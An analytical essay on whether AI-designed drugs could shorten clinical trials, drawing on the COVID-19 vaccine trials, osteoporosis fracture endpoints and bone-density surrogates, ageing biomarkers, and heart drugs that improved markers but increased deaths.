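A vaccine's efficacy is the percentage by which it reduces the rate of illness. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 8 of 17,411 vaccinated people fell ill (0.05%), compared with 162 of 17,511 on placebo (0.93%). The first rate is about a twentieth of the second, so the efficacy is 95%. The table combines counts from *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*, the Pfizer–BioNTech confidence interval from *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, and follow-up times from the FDA's briefing documents on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine (FDA, 2020) and the Moderna vaccine (FDA, 2020).

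| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Time between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95% confidence interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |
| Median safety follow-up after the second dose | 2 months | 7 weeks, later 9 |

All 30 severe cases in Moderna's trial occurred in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy was lower for people aged 65 and over (86.4%) than for younger adults (95.6%), but the confidence interval for the older group runs from 61.4% to 95.5%, so the difference could be due to chance.

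### What made them fast

The two days of design in January drew on years of earlier experiments. Research on related coronaviruses had pointed to the spike as the right target, and had shown that two small changes to its sequence hold it in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. Moderna had already enrolled more than 1,400 people in trials of other vaccines, and its COVID-19 vaccine was its tenth against an infectious disease to reach human testing. It had also planned a drill with the NIH to test how fast they could respond to a new virus, according to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*. Its Zika vaccine had taken ten months, a company record at the time. A company with an entirely new kind of treatment would have had to do much of this groundwork first.

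Second, the companies overlapped the phases. Moderna's phase I volunteers were due to stay under observation for a year after their second dose, but the company began phase III in late July, using early phase I results to choose the dose. Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in a single study. They began the large phase on 27 July and kept enrolling until 14 November, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*. Moderna took about four and a half months to get from the first phase I injection to phase III, while Insilico took 25 months just to get from its last phase IIa patient to its first phase III patient.

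Overlapping trial phases and making doses early is expensive, and a company loses the money if the vaccine fails. Others covered much of Moderna's financial risk, which let it move faster without anyone having to accept weaker evidence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, paid for the first batch, and Moderna was already making phase II doses when the first phase I volunteer was injected. By December, Moderna had received $2.5 billion from the American government, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

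The last reason was the pandemic itself. Moderna's trial had recorded 95 cases by 7 November and 196 by 21 November. The count doubled in two weeks because infections were surging and because more participants had passed the fourteen-day mark. Vaccine researchers can't rely on a surge in infections. In Liberia in 2015, the Ebola epidemic died down before researchers testing two vaccines could find out how well either one protected people.

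### Fewer events for larger effects

Both companies ran event-driven trials, which end once a set number of outcomes, here COVID-19 cases, has occurred. The statistical power of such a trial depends mainly on the number of cases, because people who stay well provide little information about whether a vaccine works. Enrolling more participants helps because cases accumulate sooner.

For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of events is

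D = 4(z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln HR)²

D is the total number of events in both groups. HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, and ln is the natural logarithm. α is the accepted risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and β is the accepted risk of missing a real one. The two z values express these risks as numbers of standard errors, the usual unit of statistical uncertainty. z_α/2 is 1.96 when α is 5%, and z_β is 0.84 when β is 20%, which statisticians call 80% power.

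The formula follows from the uncertainty in the measured hazard ratio. If the events split roughly evenly between the groups, the standard error of ln HR is about 2/√D. For the trial to detect a real effect 80% of the time, ln HR must lie 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors from zero. Solving for D gives the formula.

With these values, the numerator is about 31.4. If a drug prevents a fifth of events, its hazard ratio is 0.8 and (ln 0.8)² is 0.0498, so the trial needs about 631 events. If it prevents half, the hazard ratio is 0.5 and (ln 0.5)² is 0.480, so the trial needs about 66.

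Suppose 10,000 patients join a trial on the same day, and 2% of the control group has an event each year. For the weaker drug, about 180 events occur a year, and the trial takes three and a half years. For the stronger drug, only about 150 occur a year because the drug prevents more of them, but the trial still ends in just over five months. The difference in effect size alone makes the trial eight times faster. The sponsor may instead choose to run a smaller trial, which would save money but no time.

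So Amodei has a good argument for trials of this kind. In an interview, he also guessed that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if everyone is confident in a drug, its makers still have to recruit patients and wait for the endpoint.

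Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. Even if researchers are certain that a drug prevents a fifth of events, they still need to observe 631 events to prove it. But better drugs might also have larger effects, which would shorten event-driven trials. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, though she doesn't consider this a general solution. Her objection is stronger for diseases whose outcomes take years to appear than for COVID-19, which makes people ill within days of infection.

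The vaccine trials could have stopped on far fewer cases than they collected. The FDA wanted an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases and Moderna for 151, because they had to allow for a much weaker vaccine. With 95% efficacy, about 19 of the first 20 cases should occur in the placebo group. If the true efficacy were only 30%, the placebo group would have at least 19 of the first 20 cases in only about one in 2,700 trials. In mid-November, Moderna's trial was collecting 20 cases every three days.

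The formula becomes unreliable for such a strong vaccine because it assumes that events split fairly evenly between the trial's groups. Applied literally, it gives a requirement of only four cases. But needing fewer than 20 wouldn't make a trial much faster, because something else would already be limiting its speed.

### Safety takes as long as before

For these vaccines, the remaining delay was mostly for safety follow-up. The FDA required a median follow-up of at least two months after the second dose because problems with vaccines have historically appeared within that time (Medical Xpress, 2020). Moderna's data from 7 November already showed 90 COVID-19 cases in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, but the company applied for authorization only on 30 November, when its median follow-up had passed two months (Healio, 2020).

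The doses were 28 days apart, so even if Moderna had recruited all 30,000 people on the first day, the trial would have taken about 89 days. It took 126 days, from late July to the application. A trial of a vaccine with 100% efficacy would have taken just as long.

The size of the safety group matters as much as the length of follow-up. Under the rule of three, if none of n people suffers a particular harm, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case among n people is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand harm therefore takes about 3,000 people, however well the treatment works.

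About 19,000 vaccinated people in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial were followed for a median of two months. If none of them had a particular reaction, its rate within that time was probably below one in 6,300. The trials were less informative about conditions that also occur without the vaccine. Four vaccinated people in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial developed Bell's palsy, a temporary weakness of the face, and nobody on placebo did. In Moderna's trial, three vaccinated people and one person on placebo developed it. The FDA noted that the four cases in the Pfizer–BioNTech trial were no more than expected in the general population, and that Moderna's data could not establish whether the vaccine was the cause. Across both trials, there were seven cases on vaccine and one on placebo. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

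After millions of vaccinations in 2021, doctors found that both vaccines occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. It mainly affects young men, very roughly one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 of them after the second dose, and the trials had vaccinated far fewer young men than that. Most cases start within a week, so a longer trial of the same size would probably have missed it too, whereas one ten times larger might have caught it. For rare harms that appear quickly, the number of people observed matters more than how long they are followed. A health service that monitors millions of people can find these harms soon after rollout, but harms that develop slowly still take time to detect.

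### Could approval have come in two months?

Amodei thinks regulators "arguably should have" approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. He doesn't say when the two months begin. If they begin with the first injection, as his nine months do, approval would have come in mid-May 2020.

At that point Moderna had vaccinated 45 healthy adults, 15 at each of three doses, and the last of them were just getting their second injection. The early antibody results were good, and every volunteer tested went on to produce antibodies that could block the virus, at levels similar to those of many people who had recovered from COVID-19. But nobody knew what level would protect against the disease, and the company had not chosen a dose. At the highest dose, 3 of 14 volunteers had severe but temporary reactions to the second injection. Even if none of the 45 had some other harm, that would only show, by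 the rule of three, that it affected fewer than one in 15 people.

Still, many people died of COVID-19 during the wait. The FDA's two briefing documents reported over 260,000 American deaths by 30 November and over 296,000 by 11 December. If regulators had let elderly people choose the vaccine in May, and factories could have supplied it, early access would have saved many lives. One could reasonably argue that in an emergency this expected benefit outweighs the risk of backing a bad vaccine.

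The argument relies on knowing that the vaccine would work, which antibody results alone could not establish. The German company CureVac also developed an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, and its early antibody results were encouraging. But in a phase III trial with about 40,000 people, it was only 48% effective, just below the FDA's minimum. New variants may explain part of the shortfall, but approving all three vaccines on phase I data would have meant approving one that was much weaker than the others.

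Two months are also too short to run phases I and III in sequence. Each round of testing for Moderna's vaccine needs 28 days between doses and another 14 before protection is measured, so two rounds take at least 84 days. The FDA's safety requirement extends phase III to 89 days. With 42 days for phase I and perhaps 18 for review, the minimum is about five months, assuming instant recruitment, no pauses and plenty of infections in early summer. Moderna took nine months, almost twice as long. A two-month schedule would have required regulators to give up either phase III or most of the safety follow-up.

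Early authorisation also makes it harder to learn how long protection lasts. Once a vaccine is available, researchers can hardly ask people in the placebo group to go without it, and vaccinating them ends the long-term comparison, as *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out. Moderna's blinded comparison ended with a median follow-up of 5.3 months and an efficacy of 93.2%, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*. An earlier authorisation would have made the follow-up even shorter. Governments could have recovered some of the lost information by allocating the scarce first doses by lottery and comparing the winners with those still waiting.

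### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the disease, so they don't have to wait for people to catch it. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for COVID-19 vaccines in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people later offered to take part.

Challenge trials need far fewer people than phase III trials. In the first COVID-19 challenge study, researchers in London put virus into the noses of unvaccinated young adults, and about half became infected. At that rate, testing a vaccine that prevents 95% of infections on 36 vaccinated and 36 unvaccinated people would produce about 20 cases within weeks. The phase III trials needed tens of thousands of people because only about one in a hundred on placebo fell ill.

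Many ethicists and doctors objected to infecting healthy people with a potentially fatal virus that had no reliable cure and unknown lasting effects. Supporters answered that for healthy people in their twenties the risk of death was probably around one in 10,000 or lower. People are allowed to donate a kidney to a stranger, which has carried a similar or higher risk of death. The comparison is fair for the risk of death but much weaker for long-term illness, because doctors had followed kidney donors for decades but COVID-19 patients for less than a year.

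Another objection is that young, healthy volunteers mostly get mild infections, while the vaccine's main purpose was to keep older people alive. Supporters proposed comparing antibody levels in the two age groups to estimate whether the vaccine would also protect older people. This might have worked reasonably well for Moderna's vaccine, given the later phase III results in older people, but regulators would have had to rely on the estimate before seeing those results.

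Challenge trials also take time to prepare. Researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards, find a dose that infects people without making them very ill, and get ethical approval. The London team infected its first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the FDA authorised both vaccines. Supporters blame the late start, since the British government announced its funding only in October 2020. If scientists had begun preparing in February 2020, they might have been ready by the summer, though perhaps not much before phase III began.

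A few dozen vaccinated volunteers also can't show that a vaccine is safe for hundreds of millions of people. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith therefore wanted to pair the challenge trial with a larger safety study, in which thousands of people would get the vaccine without being deliberately infected. That study would still have taken 89 days, with two doses 28 days apart and two months of follow-up.

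## Osteoporosis drugs: waiting for fractures

Fractures from osteoporosis, the gradual loss of bone, occur much more slowly than COVID-19 cases. Someone with fragile bones may go years without breaking one, so researchers need years to show that a drug prevents fractures, even if everyone expects it to work. Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example in her argument against Amodei's forecast of one-year trials.

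Teslo separates a trial's chance of success from its speed, and also distinguishes trials meant for learning from those meant for validation. Small early trials are mostly for learning how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds, and researchers can soon try something else. Phase III is mostly for validation, which means confirming that the drug works and is safe.

Teslo doubts that AI will make validation a formality by designing drugs that almost always work, because AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which resemble patients only roughly. These systems will need far more data from human trials before their predictions are nearly certain.

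### Good candidates, few trials

Researchers can already predict fairly well what an osteoporosis drug will do to human bone. They remove a rat's ovaries, which causes bone loss much like that after menopause, and test whether the drug prevents it. The review *Preclinical Rodent Models for Human Bone Disease* calls this rat an excellent predictor of how drugs affect bone mass and strength in women. Teslo credits the rat model for osteoporosis drugs' phase III success rate of 83.7%, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet she counts only two candidates in late-stage development. She blames the trials, which she says typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

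The 57.8% is BIO's average. The 83.7% is harder to trace, but Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the data company GlobalData found a similar rate, 83%, in 18 years of records, and applies that rate to a near-copy of an existing drug. Such copies rarely fail, so if GlobalData's records include many of them, the rate for new drugs is lower.

Even if the 84% success rate in phase III is right, the rat experiments may explain only part of it. Companies usually measure bone density in phase II, so they enter phase III with good evidence from women as well as rats, and they have every reason to be selective before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Success from phase I to approval is much rarer. *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis* reports that fewer than 15% of the osteoporosis candidates that entered phase I between 1990 and 2020 won approval. If 84% of those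 that reached phase III succeeded there, and regulators approved nine in ten of the successes, then fewer than one in five candidates reached phase III. That is not much better than BIO's average of 15% for reaching that phase.

Teslo takes the trial figures from her case study in the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis*, a series on surrogate endpoints. The upper end of her range of 10,000 to 16,000 participants comes from odanacatib, a Merck drug tested on more than 16,000 women. It prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it after finding more strokes among the women who took it. The programme lasted 12 years and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. Romosozumab, approved in 2019, needed just over 11,000 participants across two trials. Teslo's range therefore looks high for a single trial, but not for all the trials a company must run to get one drug approved.

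Only two candidates remain for a disease that affects more than 10 million Americans. They are EB613, a pill from Entera Bio, and AGA2118, an antibody from Angitia, which the case study places in phase II.

### How long the fractures take

Denosumab, an antibody that slows the breakdown of bone, is an example of a drug that took years to test. *Denosumab for prevention of fractures in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis* (2009) describes its phase III trial, which enrolled 7,868 women aged 60 to 90. The women received an injection of either the drug or a placebo every six months for three years.

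Over the three years, 1.2% of the women on placebo broke a hip, or about 0.4% a year. Denosumab reduced the risk by 40%, to 0.24% a year. With two equal groups, the average is 0.32% a year, so 8,000 women would have about 26 hip fractures a year. The standard formula for event-driven trials requires 120 hip fractures for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction this large, and the trial would take 4.7 years to reach that number. The next table repeats the calculation for other fractures, using the three-year rates that NEJM Clinician reports.

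| Fracture | Rate on placebo | Rate on denosumab | Reduction in risk | Fractures needed | Years with 8,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 7.2% | 2.3% | 68% | 24 | 0.2 |
| Anywhere but the spine | 8.0% | 6.5% | about 20% | 631 | 3.3 |
| Hip | 1.2% | 0.7% | 40% | 120 | 4.7 |

Following about 1,500 women for one year would have been enough for spine fractures, the trial's main endpoint. The trial was larger and longer because doctors also want to know about other fractures, above all hip fractures. According to the Institute for Progress, a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year.

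This supports both Amodei and Teslo, because a large effect does give a quick answer, at least on one endpoint. The next table shows the hip calculation with one thing changed at a time.

| Trial | Hip fractures needed | Hip fractures per year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 women, drug prevents 40% | 120 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Drug prevents 70% instead | 22 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Women at twice the risk | 120 | 51 | 2.3 |
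| 16,000 women | 120 | 51 | 2.3 |
| All three changes together | 22 | 83 | 0.3 |
| 8,000 women, new drug prevents 20% more than denosumab does | 631 | 17 | 36.5 |

AI could help most directly by designing the stronger drug. It might also find women at higher risk by reading scans and medical records. In the denosumab trial, women aged 75 and over on placebo broke hips at about twice the average rate, so recruiting women with double the risk is realistic, but a trial restricted to them would provide weaker evidence about everyone else. Doubling the number of participants mostly takes money and hospitals, though software can speed up the search for patients. None of these changes makes any woman's fracture happen sooner. The three months in the fifth row are too short in practice because a drug needs time to strengthen bone.

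New drugs increasingly face the situation in the last row. Because effective treatments exist, doctors are reluctant to give women at high risk a placebo for years. If the control group takes denosumab instead, it has fewer fractures, and the new drug can do better only by preventing some of those that remain. Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, warned in 2008 that partly effective drugs were making their successors harder to test. Better drug design would make this worse, since each success would mean comparing the next candidate with a more effective treatment.

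### Replacing fractures with bone density

Bouxsein's solution was to replace fractures with a surrogate endpoint, bone mineral density. Doctors have measured it with low-dose X-rays since the 1980s, and women with denser bones have fewer fractures. Density changes in every patient, whereas only a few have a fracture, so a trial that measures density can be much smaller.

Companies had previously used bone density as a stand-in for fractures when testing drugs. Then, in a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride made women's bones denser without preventing fractures, because it changed the bone mineral and made it more brittle. From the mid-1990s, makers of new osteoporosis drugs had to show that their drugs reduced fractures. To restore trust in density, researchers had to show that fractures fall by a predictable amount when a drug raises it. Comparing women with high and low bone density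 could not show this, because bones can be dense for many reasons other than treatment.

In 2013 Bouxsein and colleagues founded a project called SABRE to collect the evidence. They eventually obtained the individual records of 160,000 participants in 52 randomised trials run by about 15 companies, according to *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), a statement from ASBMR, the bone researchers' professional society.

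Their main test treats each trial as a single data point. For each one, the researchers calculate how much more density rose on the drug than on placebo, and plot this against the drug's effect on fractures. They then fit a line:

ln HR = a + b · ΔBMD

HR is the hazard ratio for fractures, ΔBMD is the difference in density gain in percentage points, and a and b are constants estimated from the trials. If density is a good surrogate, b is negative and the trials lie close to the line. The usual measure of closeness is r², the share of the variation in fracture reduction explained by differences in density gain. An r² of 1 would mean that density predicts the effect on fractures perfectly, and researchers often treat 0.65 as the threshold for a strong surrogate.

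The line also provides a pass mark, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest density gain at which the line still predicts fewer fractures with a 95% margin for error. *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) applied both tests to 22 placebo-controlled trials, 14 or 15 of which had the data for the 24-month figures.

| Fracture | r² after 12 months | r² after 24 months | Density gain required at 24 months |
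|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.43% |
| Anywhere but the spine | 0.27 | 0.53 | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 | 3.07% |

Density is therefore a strong surrogate for spine fractures, but a trial could count those fairly quickly anyway. It is a weaker surrogate for hip fractures, which take the longest to count. The 95% confidence interval for the hip value is wide, from 0.02 to 0.65, partly because hip fractures are rare even in large trials, which makes each drug's effect on them uncertain.

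Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density*, checked how often a drug that raised bone density past the threshold for a type of fracture had also reduced that type of fracture. It had in 27 of 28 cases from the trials used to set the thresholds, and in 10 of 11 cases from other trials, where the exception was fluoride. These success rates are inflated because Eastell and colleagues left out cases with too few fractures, and judged what was too few from the effect observed in each trial. The test would therefore tend to exclude a drug that raised density but hardly affected fractures, instead of counting it as a failure.

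Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical check in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*. They repeatedly drew small groups of patients at random from large completed trials and tested whether bone density in each group would have led to the right conclusion about fractures. With more than 500 patients per group, it did at least 90% of the time for all three trials with hip data and for nine of the eleven with spine data.

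### Twelve years to approve a measurement

The FDA (2025) accepted bone density as a surrogate endpoint on 19 December 2025. A company may now use the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as the endpoint of a phase III trial in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It no longer has to negotiate the endpoint separately for each drug.

The decision took twelve years, although nobody had to invent the measurement or run a new trial. The researchers needed until 2018 to assemble and analyse the records. Some records had changed hands several times through mergers and licensing deals, and each owner had its own legal terms. SABRE had about $2 million for the whole period, part of it from the National Dairy Council, and its leaders did the work alongside their university jobs. They sent the FDA a first letter in 2018 and a full plan in November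 2023 (ASBMR, 2023). In March 2024, the agency promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but it took 21 months.

AI could have reduced some of this work, for example by converting records from different companies into a common format, but it could hardly have got companies to share their data or got the FDA to make a decision. More money and a legal duty to share trial data would probably have saved more time than better statistics.

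The gain in speed is at most three years, since the FDA says fracture trials can take two to five years and the shorter trials would take two. The Institute for Progress expects these shorter trials to last less than 18 months, but the FDA's terms require 24. The gain in throughput is much larger. A trial like denosumab's enrolls 8,000 women, enough for eight to sixteen trials of 500 to 1,000 patients. Each of these smaller trials might cost under $100 million.

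Smaller trials reveal less about safety. If none of 250 women taking a drug suffers a particular harm, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 83. Odanacatib passed every bone-density threshold and prevented fractures, but a trial of 500 people would almost certainly have missed its stroke risk.

Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, adds that a drug that works in a new way might need further evidence, because the link between bone density and fractures was established with the kinds of drugs already tested. AI might discover such drugs, and the quick endpoint, bone density, is least reliable for them.

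### Quick endpoints attract research

Trial length also influences which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams. The FDA accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would increase investment by 7% to 23%.

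A company normally patents a drug before testing it on people, and the patent keeps running during the trials. Each extra year of testing leaves one less year to sell the drug without competition. Investors also discount profits that come later.

The comparison alone doesn't prove that endpoints caused the difference. Doctors can sample a blood cancer with a needle, for example, which makes it easier to study than a tumour deep in the body. But Budish and his colleagues also found that private companies avoided long trials more than publicly funded researchers did, as one would expect if patents and impatient investors were to blame.

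If the estimate holds for osteoporosis and compounds from year to year, cutting trials from five years to two would raise investment by 23% to 86%, before counting the savings from smaller trials. The field might still be fairly small. Cheap older drugs already work reasonably well, and fewer than 15% of people who have had a fracture receive any treatment. Romosozumab sold poorly because of its price, its injections and a warning about heart risks. Faster trials would not solve these commercial problems.

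Teslo concludes that if AI supplies better drug candidates while trials stay slow, money will go to diseases with quick endpoints, and treatment for other diseases will fall further behind. So a large increase in new drugs could still include very few for diseases that develop over decades.

### Ageing, where the endpoint is death

Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because proving that a drug prolongs life or health would mean following large numbers of people for decades. The length of the trial depends a good deal on the participants' age. About 2% of Americans aged 70 die each year. If a drug prevents a fifth of deaths, a trial needs 631 deaths to detect the effect. At a constant death rate, a trial of 3,000 people aged 70 would reach that number in about twelve years. Because the risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years of age, nine years might be enough. A trial of a drug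 that people have to start taking at 40 would need decades.

The best-known proposal for a shorter trial is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), which would test a cheap diabetes drug on about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Its endpoint would combine death with the onset of several diseases of old age, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. These events are more common than deaths alone. If 5% of the control group had one each year, the trial would record 631 events in under five years. But the drug might delay heart attacks without affecting ageing in general, so the researchers would have to check that it delayed several of the diseases. They have also struggled for years to raise the money. Metformin's patents have expired, so companies have little to gain from proving that it works.

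In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that the most important missing piece might be "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. With a marker that stayed reliable, researchers could see within months whether a treatment slowed ageing, and adjust the treatment.

The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age or risk of death from chemical tags on DNA. Some predict death fairly well in untreated people, but the same kind of evidence proved insufficient for bone density. In a two-year trial of calorie restriction in about 220 healthy adults, one clock slowed by 2% to 3%, while two others showed no clear change. Nobody can yet say which clock was right, because the participants will live for decades. AI also makes the Goodhart problem harder. If software searches millions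 of molecules for ones that lower a clock's reading, it may well find some that do so without slowing ageing, just as fluoride raised bone density without making bones stronger.

AI might find a better marker, but validating it requires data from long human trials, a problem that Transformer, a publication about AI, describes as "a bit circular". Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers have no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Ageing research is also worse off than osteoporosis research was in 2013. SABRE could fit its line because companies had already tested many drugs with different effects on fractures, whereas no drug has been shown to slow ageing in people. Without data from successful drugs, no statistical method could show how many years of life a given change in an ageing clock is worth.

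Old trials could partly solve this problem. Some large studies of heart and cancer drugs stored blood from thousands of participants and recorded who died. Researchers could measure candidate markers in those samples now and test whether the treatments that prolonged life also changed the markers, much as SABRE did with old bone scans. Negotiating this would take years, which is still faster than waiting decades, but it would cover only the treatments in those trials, most of which targeted a single disease. The first drugs that act on ageing itself would still need long trials. If several of these drugs worked and a marker tracked their effects, trials of later drugs could rely on that marker.

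## Heart drugs that improved a marker and raised deaths

Sodium fluoride made women's bones denser without preventing fractures. In two large trials of heart drugs, one begun in 1987 and the other stopped in 2006, the drugs improved patients' markers as doctors had hoped but increased deaths. If a much better reasoner could have predicted those deaths from the evidence then available, some phase III trials might be unnecessary.

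### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have premature ventricular beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and doctors in the 1980s often prescribed drugs to suppress them (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Sudden death usually comes from ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. A badly timed extra beat can set off fibrillation, so suppressing the extra beats should reduce deaths.

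Earlier trials had been too small to test this idea, according to Wiki Journal Club. After an encouraging pilot study, the US government's heart institute launched the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes a plan to enrol 4,400 patients at 27 centres from June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether they suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The investigators were so confident the drugs were safe that they first planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit.

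In April 1989 they stopped giving patients two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. The final count covers a mean of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in all of these patients before the comparison began, but patients who took them during the comparison died 2.4 times as often as those who did not. There was about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

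Echt and her colleagues could not say why the drugs raised deaths. Most cardiologists now accept that the cause is the way both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In healthy muscle, this suppresses stray beats. In muscle that is short of blood, the signal already travels slowly, and slowing it further can let it circle around the damaged patch and restart the contraction repeatedly until the heart fibrillates. The pattern of deaths fits this explanation, because the drugs seem to have made heart attacks deadlier but not more frequent. Non-fatal events were about equally common in the two groups, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

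The investigators kept testing the third drug, moricizine, which had not shown the same harm. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they now recruited patients at higher risk, no more than 90 days after a heart attack. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Patients who took moricizine for longer did no better than those on placebo.

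### Raising HDL cholesterol

Statins prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. Many patients on statins still have heart attacks, so researchers looked for something else to treat (Neeli and Rader, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein (CETP) Inhibitors*). HDL, the "good" cholesterol, was the obvious candidate because people who have more of it have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

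Pfizer tested torcetrapib in a phase III trial called ILLUMINATE. All 15,067 participants were at high risk of heart disease and took the statin atorvastatin. Half of them also took 60 mg of torcetrapib a day, and the others took a placebo. The company planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin (7,533 patients) | Atorvastatin alone (7,534 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
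|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 464 | 373 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 | 59 | 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) |

After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL had fallen by 25%. Their systolic blood pressure had also risen by 5.4 mmHg, along with their sodium and aldosterone, and their potassium had fallen. Aldosterone is a hormone that raises blood pressure by making the kidneys keep sodium and shed potassium.

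The rise in blood pressure cannot explain the extra heart attacks by itself. As a rule of thumb from large trials, lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L reduces major cardiovascular events by about a fifth, and so does lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.5 mmol/L and raised pressure by 5.4 mmHg, which gives an expected hazard ratio of

0.8^0.5 × 0.8^(−0.54) ≈ 1.01

The two effects should have cancelled out, but the observed ratio was 1.25. Something else must have caused most of the harm, and the higher HDL did not make up for it.

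Aldosterone is the main suspected cause of the extra deaths. Rader (2007) argued in an editorial that it probably contributed, because it damages blood vessels directly as well as raising blood pressure, and because patients whose blood salts changed more were more likely to die of cardiovascular causes. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) adds that patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality. Both observations are only clues, because the trial did not randomly assign patients to large or small changes in blood salts or blood pressure.

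Later drugs helped to distinguish torcetrapib's own faults from faults in the idea behind it. Anacetrapib blocks CETP without raising aldosterone. *Safety of anacetrapib* (2010) used a trial's early results to estimate a 94% probability that the drug would not increase cardiovascular events by 25%, the increase seen with torcetrapib. In a much larger trial, anacetrapib later reduced coronary events by about 9%, which its effect on LDL can explain. Two other CETP blockers raised HDL substantially but did not prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib therefore had a harmful side effect, and raising HDL probably brought no benefit to outweigh it.

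### What a better reasoner could have known

There is a strong case that researchers could have foreseen torcetrapib's harm. Smaller trials had already shown that the drug raised blood pressure, and blocking CETP didn't obviously explain the rise, so there was reason to look for another effect. Mice and rats offer an inexpensive test. They naturally lack CETP, which means any change in their blood pressure must come from some other action of the drug. When researchers ran this test after ILLUMINATE, the animals' blood pressure rose. Torcetrapib also made adrenal cells in a dish produce more aldosterone. Trials published in 1999 and 2003 had shown that blocking aldosterone saves the lives of some heart patients, so there was good reason to worry about a drug that raised it.

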